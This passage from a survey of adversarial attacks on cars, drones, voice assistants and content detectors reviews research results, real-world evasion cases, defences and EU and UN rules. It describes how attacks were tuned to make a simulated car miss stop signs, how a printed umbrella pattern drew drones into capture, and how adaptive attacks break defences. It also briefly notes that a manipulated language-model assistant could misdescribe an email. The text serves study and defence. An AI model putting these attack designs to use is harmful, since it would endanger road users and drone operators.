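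Other attacks worked mainly when the car was still too far from the sign for them to prevent it from stopping in time. The attack by Zhao and colleagues hid the sign from YOLO v3 in most frames beyond 20 metres, but the detector still found it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. The simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph, so it registered the sign in time to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car. Their first change concerned the size of the sign in the picture. A sign of width L at distance D appears with a width of

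s = L · f / D

where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the car spends equal time on every metre of road, so the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s². The camera records four times as many frames with the sign 40 pixels wide as with it 80 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns on all sizes equally, which wasted effort on the last few metres. The second change was to ignore distances at which the car could no longer stop, or was still too far away to detect the sign.

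With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, though it varied widely. Against YOLO v5, it was 100% at 35 mph but only 10% at 25 mph, and even the 10% required a further adjustment. The original attacks had therefore failed partly because they were designed for the wrong goal.

Earlier attacks on pedestrian detection already had system-level effects. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern led to a collision with its wearer in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned version did so in 82%. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no collision rate for ordinary clothes, so part of the 47% may come from detectors missing pedestrians even without the pattern.

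Attacks can be tested outside a simulator on drones that follow a person. Such a drone usually maintains its distance by keeping the box around its target at a constant size. If an attack shrinks the box by half, the drone behaves as if the person had moved twice as far away, and moves closer until the box returns to its old size. A drone following at ten metres would end up at five.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a pattern printed on an umbrella to draw a pursuing drone closer. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone. The attack worked in every trial on a drone the researchers had built themselves, whose tracking model they knew. They report that it also worked on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, without access to the drones' models, and that the demonstrations ended with these drones captured or crashed. This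 is stronger evidence than the simulated attacks on trackers, because the attack kept working as the drone's movements changed its camera's view.

### Where attacks lose their effect

These tests suggest five places where an attack that works on a model can fail on a product. In most cases, the researchers changed more than one thing at once, so another explanation is possible.

| Where | Evidence | Other possible explanation |
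|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an unknown model | The attack computed on DeepSpeech failed on all three cloud services, even as a file | The copy of the attack may have been weaker than the original |
| Air or print | SMACK fell from 8 of 10 on Google's service to 4 of 10 on Google Home | The service and the speaker may use different recognisers |
| Preprocessing | Devil's Whisper failed on every assistant, while plain speech in the same music got through | As for SMACK |
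| Memory | In calculations, transferred hiding attacks fell from 39% of frames to 13% of approaches | The car without a memory also resisted |
| People nearby | Garbled commands that the services understood had fairly high intelligibility scores | Nobody asked listeners in the assistant tests |

Attacks seem to lose less of their effectiveness when printed than when played as sound through a room. In the car study, the printed hiding attacks still fooled the open detectors they were computed on in about half to nearly nine tenths of frames.

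Attackers who know about these losses can design for each of them. For preprocessing, *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) introduces an attack that changes the compressed representation inside a neural audio codec (software that encodes sound compactly) instead of the sound wave. A perturbation made there should be more likely to survive compression.

People are the least studied of the five. A passenger might notice odd music, and a road crew might remove a strange sticker, but testing on a car park roof involved no passers-by, and the loudspeaker tests had no unsuspecting listeners.

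### How much a run of failures proves

These samples are too small to show that products are safe. An attack that works one time in ten would still fail in all of ten independent attempts 35% of the time. The exact 95% interval for 0 successes in 10 attempts runs from zero to about 31%. The upper limit is 31% because an attack with that success rate would fail all ten times about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰), which is the usual cut-off for such an interval.

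If the five assistants were interchangeable, their results could be pooled, and 50 failures of Devil's Whisper would lower the upper limit on its success rate to about 7%. But the assistants run different software, and a recording that has failed on one may be more likely to fail on the others.

The same caution applies to the successes on the cars. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and three failures with one as high as 71%. These exact intervals are very wide, but they can be calculated even when the results don't vary, although Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that the lack of variation prevented them from calculating statistical significance for single combinations. They stopped at three runs because testing one car already took over two hours, and 30 runs per sign would have taken more than ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

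They also argue that more runs would probably give the same result, because each run gives the car many separate chances to detect the sign. This is a good argument for the two successes. If each run had ten independent moments when the car could detect the sign, three successful runs would mean the attack hid it 30 times in a row, which puts the success rate at each moment above about 88%. The argument doesn't work for the failures, because a single detection spoils a run. An attack that hid the sign 90% of the time at each of ten moments would still fail in all three runs 28% of the time.

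More runs would narrow these intervals, but only for the attacks tested. One was computed on DeepSpeech, a recogniser that was already old in 2023, and another, RP2, dates from 2017. In the year FakeBob failed on every assistant, Duan and colleagues reported that their newer attack on checks of a speaker's identity worked about half the time on three smart speakers. The car study left out the redesigned attacks by Wang, Luo and colleagues because nobody had shown that they transfer to other models. It is still unknown whether those attacks would make a real car miss a stop sign at 35 mph.

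## Recorded uses outside the laboratory

Researchers staged almost every attack described so far. Criminals, advertisers and protesters have also misled recognition systems, but few of their methods count as hidden manipulation. A case counts only if somebody meant to mislead the system, people didn't notice the manipulation, and the model misread its input rather than correctly reading something it shouldn't have trusted.

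| Case | Deliberate? | Hidden from people? | Exploited the model's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered explicit images in illicit adverts, 2018 | Yes | No, the edits were obvious | Yes |
| Phishing pages that a commercial detector was unsure about, 2022 | Often, but some may be careless copies | Some of them | Yes |
| Phishing pages with slight colour shifts, according to a security company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
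| Tax-invoice fraud through a face check, from 2018 | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since the face was the victim's |
| A cloned voice that persuades a person to pay | Yes | Yes, the listener mistakes the speaker | No, the person makes the mistake |
| Television advert that woke smart speakers, 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| News broadcast that set off smart speakers | No | No | No |
| Traffic cones on driverless taxis, 2023 | Yes | No | Doubtful, since the cone was real |

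Only the colour shifts pass all three tests, and the evidence for them is a security company's description without any figures.

### Altered images in illicit advertising

The most detailed study of real attackers is *Stealthy Porn* (2019), by Yuan (not the CommanderSong author), Tang and colleagues. In 2018 the researchers collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. Both forbid explicit pictures, but advertisers for sexual apps and gambling sites post them anyway, with a contact address or QR code on top.

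To find these adverts, the researchers built a program called Malèna. It selects pictures that contain text or a QR code, cuts out each person and checks the cut-outs for explicit content, so that noise elsewhere in the picture matters less. They counted an image as adversarial if Malèna flagged it and at least one of four existing detectors (from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai) missed it. They found 4,353 such images and sorted the advertisers' edits into seven kinds.

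| Edit | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as brickwork | 3.0% |
| Semi-transparent overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many advertisers combined edits, and 816 images had at least three kinds. Advertisers can make these edits without knowing anything about the detector. The researchers applied some of them to 250 ordinary explicit pictures. Turning a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder for the Google and Yahoo detectors to recognise, but turning it by 90 degrees made little difference. Green pictures were harder to detect than red ones, presumably because the detectors rely on skin colours.

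None of the 4,353 images seemed to contain an imperceptible, computed perturbation. Yuan and colleagues looked for good-quality images that got past all four detectors and found none. To check whether Malèna would have caught such images, they computed 200 against Yahoo's detector using Carlini and Wagner's method. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, and Malèna flagged 196.

This check is reassuring but has two gaps. The researchers hadn't designed the 200 images to fool Malèna, and a perturbation that also fooled it would not have appeared in the sample. Visible computed noise could also be mistaken for random noise, the most common edit in the table.

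The three largest campaigns also account for 2,458 of the images, or 56%, and 1,238 images in the largest are versions of a single picture. The study is therefore good evidence about the habits of a few busy groups. It is weaker evidence about how often altered images escape detection, because the researchers left out any image that all four detectors caught. Of the images that remained, 35.6% got past all four.

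These advertisers had a strong reason to get past the software but no reason to hide their edits from people, because an explicit advert only works if viewers can see what it shows. A smaller search of popular posts on Twitter found only six such images among 80,000, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China.

### Phishing pages that confuse image comparison

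A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors take a screenshot of the page and compare it with pictures of well-known sites. If the page closely resembles a bank's site but has the wrong address, the detector blocks it.

In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied phishing pages from a security company whose detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which human analysts then had to judge. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that they say "have been known for decades". This appears to be the case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images. The screenshots published with *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*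 cover 100 evasive pages.

The way these pages were chosen weakens the argument in the paper's title. All of them had uncertain scores from the detector. A well-computed perturbation should produce a page that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would then see it, so the queue of uncertain pages is a poor place to look for the best attacks.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of similar pages from a security company and judged most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised other pages as fakes.

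In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on a much larger collection of about 451,000 phishing sites, gathered between 2021 and 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the login form that a detector looks for, and others had removed or recoloured the logo. One page showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different typeface. But the detectors were research models, so these sites may never have faced them, and a wrong typeface may be careless copying. Some detectors also failed because a company had changed its logo since the detector's reference pictures were taken.

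The closest example to an imperceptible attack is in Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, which describes phishing pages with colours shifted too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an automated comparison fail. The company sells phishing protection and gives no count of such pages. Even if the description is accurate, an attacker can find a suitable shift by trial and error.

Many attackers avoid the comparison by keeping the fake login page from reaching the image detector. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, analysed 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. Some of the linked sites showed a harmless page to visitors that looked like automated scanners and the phishing page to everyone else. Other messages put the link in a QR code, so that the victim opened it on a personal phone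 outside the company's defences.

### A tax fraud and two public stunts

According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, two people got into a Chinese local government's tax system by replacing the camera feed to its face check with false video. They set up a shell company and, starting in 2018, sent invoices to supposed clients, fraudulently collecting $77 million.

AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that runs a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, describes it as an "adversarial attack". Both labels are misleading. The video showed the victim's face, so the software matched it correctly, and even a perfect face-recognition model would have accepted it. The attack worked because the system accepted the video as coming from a live camera.

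Fraud with a cloned voice is similarly hard to classify. It is an attack on a model when the clone gets past a bank's speaker verification system. When the clone instead persuades an employee or a relative to transfer money, the fraud may not involve a recognition model at all, and it is not evidence of how easily speaker verification can be fooled. Counting both kinds together would greatly exaggerate the number of recorded attacks on models.

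In April 2017, Burger King broadcast an advert in which an actor said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" to make Google's smart speakers read out a description of the burger. Kell (2017), in *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, described the plan on the day of the launch. Everyone in the room could hear the question, and the speakers recognised it correctly but could not tell a television from their owner. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) reports that Google soon stopped its speakers from answering the advert, although they still answered when a person asked the same question. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King’s Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, called the stunt outrageous but not illegal.

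The same thing had already happened by accident when a San Diego broadcast made viewers' Amazon Echo speakers try to order dollhouses, according to Digiday. The device handles deliberate and accidental triggers in much the same way, so the maker's records alone might not show whether anyone meant to trigger it.

In 2023, opponents of driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A car stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The group Safe Street Rebel did this dozens of times in a few months, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). The group acted openly, to attract attention.

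The reason the trick worked is less clear. Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as a sign of an emergency. Ziwen Wan, a researcher quoted by KQED, suggested that developers make such cars overly cautious, though he had studied open-source software, not these companies' cars. Neither company answered KQED's question about it. Under either explanation, the car presumably detected a real cone and then followed a cautious rule. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the protests had little impact on its fleet. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that Waymo called them "vandalism".

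### Incident databases and practitioners

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work, rather than a new search, for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

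In December 2025, Mitchell reported in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that the ATLAS database had added a case in which attackers used face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass a remote identity check. The attackers were employees of iProov, a company that sells face verification, working in a test environment. The case is evidence that the method can work, but it wasn't a crime, so ATLAS entries can't all be counted as crimes.

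Apruzzese and colleagues trace their paper to a July 2022 seminar that opened with Kathrin Grosse's survey of people who work with machine learning. Several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", and apparently did not consider most of the attacks in the research literature a problem. Their testimony is useful because they see real attacks, but they can only report those they noticed. A company that never checks for altered inputs would give the same reassuring answer whether or not it had been attacked.

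### Cheaper methods or unseen attacks?

The record is sparse, perhaps because attackers have easier methods, or because nobody detects or reports the hidden attacks they use.

Direct evidence supports the argument from cost. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Large services also make repeated querying difficult. Facebook's spam defences have several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks at scale, and they don't make decisions instantly. An attacker who has to get past every layer may learn little from each attempt.

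Researchers rarely measure what an attack costs the attacker. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own labour.

But attackers can still use computation without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as OCCAM does, and this could still produce a carefully optimised input. *A No-Defense Defense* assumes that real attackers can't reach a deployed model's gradients. That assumption is reasonable for a private intrusion detector but poor for an audio-language model whose maker has published a near copy, as AudioHijack showed.

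How likely an attack is to go unnoticed depends on the harm it does. When money is stolen, the loss shows up in the victim's accounts, and the victim has a reason to find out how it happened. If a car misses a stop sign without consequence, there may be no investigation. A silent command that opens a garage door could look like an ordinary request in the device's history. The samples from real attackers also exclude any attacks that went unnoticed, because Boulila and colleagues could study only emails that employees had found suspicious.

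The explanation that attackers have easier methods is better supported for images and web pages, because researchers examined real attackers' material and found simple edits. No comparable study exists for microphones and vehicle sensors, so the lack of recorded attacks there is much weaker evidence that none took place. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

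Examining a random sample of the inputs that a system accepted with confidence, not just the doubtful ones, could help separate the explanations. If one input in 100,000 were adversarial, a sample of about 300,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. That is too many to check by hand, but software could add faint noise to each input or run it through a second model, then flag for human review those whose result changed. This would find fragile perturbations like Carlini and Wagner's but miss those designed to survive noise or to fool other models too.

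Companies could also measure how well they detect attacks by planting some in their own products, as Yuan and colleagues did with their 200 images. If investigators found 80% of the planted attacks, and real attacks were equally easy to find, they would miss both of two real attacks only 4% of the time. If they found just 2% of the planted attacks, they would miss all of fifty real ones 36% of the time, so finding no real attacks would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

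Another test would be to see what attackers do when their easiest method stops working. If a detector learns to recognise blurred and rotated pictures, advertisers who had been choosing the easiest method should switch to the next easiest, and computed perturbations should start to appear once no simple edits work. For voice assistants, the evidence would have to include the original sound, because a transcript of "open the garage" can't show whether the command came from the owner, a television or an ultrasonic loudspeaker.

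## Defences and how far they hold

The maker of a voice assistant or a car can try to stop an attack at any point between the sensor and the final action, but one measure is unlikely to be enough. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that each defence for image classifiers tends to work against particular attacks and that none covers them all.

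### Microphones and cameras

Hardware can stop a false signal before any model processes it. An opaque cover over a microphone's chip blocks laser light, an infrared filter keeps infrared light off a camera's sensor, and a LiDAR that fingerprints its pulses rejects many false ones. But makers can't easily add such parts to products they have already sold, and the parts can make a product worse. For example, a security camera with an infrared filter can't use infrared lamps to film in the dark.

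Software might detect ultrasonic commands on existing microphones, because the squaring that makes them audible to the device also adds low-frequency sound to the recording. If the hidden command contains tones at 200 and 230 Hz, squaring produces a tone at the difference, 30 Hz, which is well below the human voice. A 30 Hz hum that rises and falls with the words therefore suggests that they arrived as ultrasound. Lorries and fans also hum at low frequencies, so the check would cause some false alarms. An attacker who knew the microphone well might also cancel the hum in advance.

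Neither approach helps against a song or a sticker, which reach the sensor as ordinary sound and light.

### Checking for a live voice

Most attacks on voice assistants are played through a loudspeaker, which leaves different patterns in the sound than a human mouth does. Void, a lightweight detector, looks for these patterns. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues recorded live speech and several attacks on an iPhone 13 Pro and measured how much of each got past Void.

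| Sound | Let through by Void |
|---|---|
| Live speech | 77% |
| Replayed recordings | 26% |
| SMACK | 20% |
| Cloned voice | 18% |
| FakeBob, SpecPatch, Devil's Whisper | 0% |

(SpecPatch is a short sound that makes a recogniser misinterpret the speech that follows. The paper's text gives 10% for cloned voices, which contradicts its own table.)

Void also rejected 23% of live speech. A household that gives 30 commands a day would have to repeat about seven of them. If attempts are independent, 95% of genuine commands get through within two tries, but an attacker with three tries gets a replayed recording through 59% of the time.

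Other detectors collect more evidence. VoiceGesture and Speaker-Sonar make the device emit ultrasound and use the reflections to check that a person is moving as they speak. ArrayID compares the sound at several microphones around a smart speaker. Wang and colleagues describe these detectors but did not test them.

A liveness check can only accept or reject audio. If an attacker plays a perturbation while the owner is talking, the check may stop the false command, but it can't recover what the owner said. It is also useless for podcasts that users upload to an assistant, since these are expected to be recordings.

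### Cleaning the input

A small perturbation often depends on fine details that the model doesn't need, so a system can try to remove those details before the model processes the input. The simplest way is to round the samples. If an attack changes a sample from 0.200 to 0.201, rounding to two decimal places removes the change, but a change of 0.05 would survive.

WaveGuard offers this and several other transformations. Downsampling discards some samples and estimates the missing ones, which removes high frequencies. Mel reconstruction converts the sound to speech features and back. Linear predictive coding rebuilds the speech from a simple model of the vocal tract. WaveGuard can also detect attacks by comparing transcripts from before and after a transformation. The two should be nearly the same for ordinary speech, but often aren't for an adversarial example. This check requires running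 the recogniser a second time.

Wang and colleagues tried four transformations on ten samples of each attack. They ran the attacks on the models the attackers had originally targeted, not on commercial assistants.

| Attack | Downsampling | Mel reconstruction | Rounding | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob, as a file | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| FakeBob, over the air | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Computed on DeepSpeech | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
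| Devil's Whisper | 8 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| SpecPatch | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| SMACK | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding stopped five of FakeBob's files but only one of the samples that were played over the air, where the perturbation was about as strong as the voice. SMACK still mostly worked because it adds no noise that a filter could remove.

These counts overstate how well the defence works, because Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the cleaned sound was matched to a different speaker or produced a different transcript, even if the result was nonsense. Downsampling and mel reconstruction, which worked best, also made the sound much worse.

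AudioPure adds a little random noise to the recording, then uses a diffusion model, a program trained to remove noise step by step, to reconstruct clean speech. The added noise should mask the perturbation, so that the diffusion model removes both.

### Adversarial training

A developer can also train the model on attacks. In the notation used earlier, with θ for the model's parameters, the developer solves

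minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the program has to find the worst permitted δ for each training example before it adjusts the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that for an ordinary step. For speech recognition, Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training and makes the model less accurate on clean speech.

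RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The table gives the leaderboard's best results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. The figures for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Pictures and training | Largest change to a colour value | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
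|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, best defended | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best defended | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best defended | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same network first in June, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Either progress has slowed or researchers have lost interest in the leaderboard.

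Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. A small study they ran suggests that people also get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 specialised chips.

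The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table differ by about one percentage point in clean accuracy, but they also differ in size and training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the defence. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the defended models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. For a car that reads thousands of ordinary signs and may never encounter an altered one, that loss of accuracy would outweigh the protection.

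The protection also fades as the permitted change grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), smaller adversarially trained networks classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. This fell to 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A sticker can change a colour value by far more than 32/255.

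### Why strong-looking defences fail

A defence can stop known attacks by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. The model remains easy to fool, but the attacker's program can no longer calculate which way to adjust the input.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount that defensive distillation, an early technique, cut the success of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. A standard search hardly moves when gradients are that small. But the gradients vanish in the network's last step, which turns raw scores into probabilities. An attacker can compute the gradient from the raw scores instead, and Carlini and Wagner soon broke the defence.

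A more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gives a classifier noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines results from its internal layers. It withstood several of the best attacks available. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its randomness and its way of combining results caused severe gradient masking, which makes it harder for attacks to find effective changes to the picture. They then designed an adaptive attack, tailored to the defence. With changes of at most 8/255 of the pixel range, this attack cut accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

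An earlier version of the critique contained a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than allowed, so it overstated how badly the defence had failed. The figures above come from the corrected version.

A useful test of an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel completely should always succeed, so if some accuracy remains, the attack isn't working properly. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that an unlimited attack left one network 16% accurate, and interprets this as a sign of gradient masking.

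To allow for this problem, RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so names this entry the most robust. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators used an attack transferred from the network the defence was built on.

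The WaveGuard results above don't include an adaptive test. An attacker who expected downsampling could add it to the transformations t in expectation over transformation and compute a perturbation that survives it. That perturbation would probably be louder, so the defence might still make the attack easier to notice.

### Guarantees and what they cover

Randomised smoothing avoids this contest by guaranteeing that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, the guarantee holds for every perturbation smaller than

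R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% gives 0 and 99% gives 2.33. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values.

A 224 × 224 picture of a stop sign with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "stop sign", R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The worst perturbation of size 0.25 would lower the share from 99% to 91%, and only one of size 0.58 or more could bring it down to 50%. This works because the noise largely hides a small perturbation, so the classifier receives much the same noisy copies from the original and altered pictures.

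A change at the 0.58 limit, spread evenly over the whole picture, alters each colour value by only 0.0015. A sticker that covers 1% of the picture and alters each of the 1,505 values there by 0.5 makes a change of size 0.5 × √1,505, or about 19, which is 33 times the limit. A shadow or a slight turn of the sign can easily exceed the limit too. The guarantee doesn't cover changes above the limit, though they won't necessarily fool the classifier.

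The system also cannot know p exactly, because it has to estimate it from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the system can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 99.3%, which gives an R of 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies agree, R rises to 0.95, but a camera taking 20 pictures a second would then need two million classifications a second. Stronger noise also raises R but makes the pictures harder to classify.

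Other methods prove robustness by analysing the network itself. RobustBench lists a 2020 model that provably classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under any attack up to 8/255. It classifies only 44.73% correctly without an attack.

### Defences tested on driving software

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these defences on OpenPilot's driving model, which estimates the distance to the car ahead. The attacks altered the part of each video frame that showed this car. The table gives the average error under the strongest attack tested, a version of projected gradient descent. A positive error means the model placed the car too far away.

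| Defence | Error, car within 20 m | Error, car at 60–80 m | Added time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1 to 2 seconds |

Random changes to the image helped at close range but made distant cars appear more than 20 metres closer than they were, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model was accurate but far too slow, since a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres while the model repairs a single frame.

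Adversarial training looks best in the table, but the retrained model underestimated distances by 43 metres on average when a distant car appeared with harmless random noise. The researchers say the training distorted the model's distance estimates at long range. This is doubtful because the same model was off by less than 1.5 metres at that range under all three computed attacks, so the 43-metre figure may be a misprint.

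They also tested a stop-sign detector, YOLOv8. Training it on sign patterns made with RP2 lowered its detection score against the single-step gradient method from 73% with no defence to 41%. Training against one kind of attack may therefore make another easier.

These results probably overstate how well all the defences work, because Chen and colleagues computed the attacks on the undefended models. The stop-sign attacks may also have been weak. Projected gradient descent left the undefended detector with a score of 95%, while random noise cut it to 70%. One would expect a well-tuned attack to lower the score more than noise does.

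### Cross-checks and confirmation

A car can check its sensors against each other and against a map. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera finds none, the car can slow down. This defends against a sticker that hides a sign, even if the car doesn't recognise the sticker. But maps go out of date, and road crews put up temporary signs that no map contains, so the car can't ignore signs that are missing from its map.

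The car also has to respond when its sources disagree. Suppose ordinary faults cause one serious disagreement every 1,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a day would then brake or hand over to a driver 1,000 times a day without any attack. A company could set the car to react only to longer or larger disagreements, but a brief attack could then succeed.

An assistant usually has more time than a car, so it can ask the user to confirm a command before acting. This works only if the attacker can't supply the answer. If a smart speaker asks aloud whether to unlock the door, an attacker's recording can include a two-second pause followed by "yes". Asking for confirmation on the owner's phone is much safer, provided the attacker doesn't control the phone.

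For an assistant that runs on a language model, ordinary code should write the confirmation message from the pending action. For an email, the message should include the real address and text, since a manipulated model could otherwise describe the email as harmless. The assistant should also ask for confirmation rarely, because people who approve twenty requests a day will soon stop reading them. It is sensible to start by requiring confirmation for unlocking doors, spending money and writing to new contacts, but not for setting a timer.

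### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate".

An amending law has given developers more time to comply with the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as identifying people in a crowd by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

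Article 15 doesn't cover many of the systems that researchers have attacked. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a bank's voice check. An ordinary voice assistant isn't on the list either. For cars, the Act leaves the details to vehicle law, and the European Commission must take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules on AI under that law.

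UN Regulation 155 already covers cybersecurity in cars. Before authorities approve a type of vehicle, the manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to that vehicle and test whether its protections work. The authorities then check a sample of those protections, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated high. The European Union and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

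Neither law specifies how large a perturbation a system must withstand, how often it may fail or whether the tester must know about the defence. Article 15 leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage, and Regulation 155 requires only "appropriate and sufficient" testing. A carmaker that rates stickers on signs as a minor threat in its risk assessment may therefore never have to test for them.
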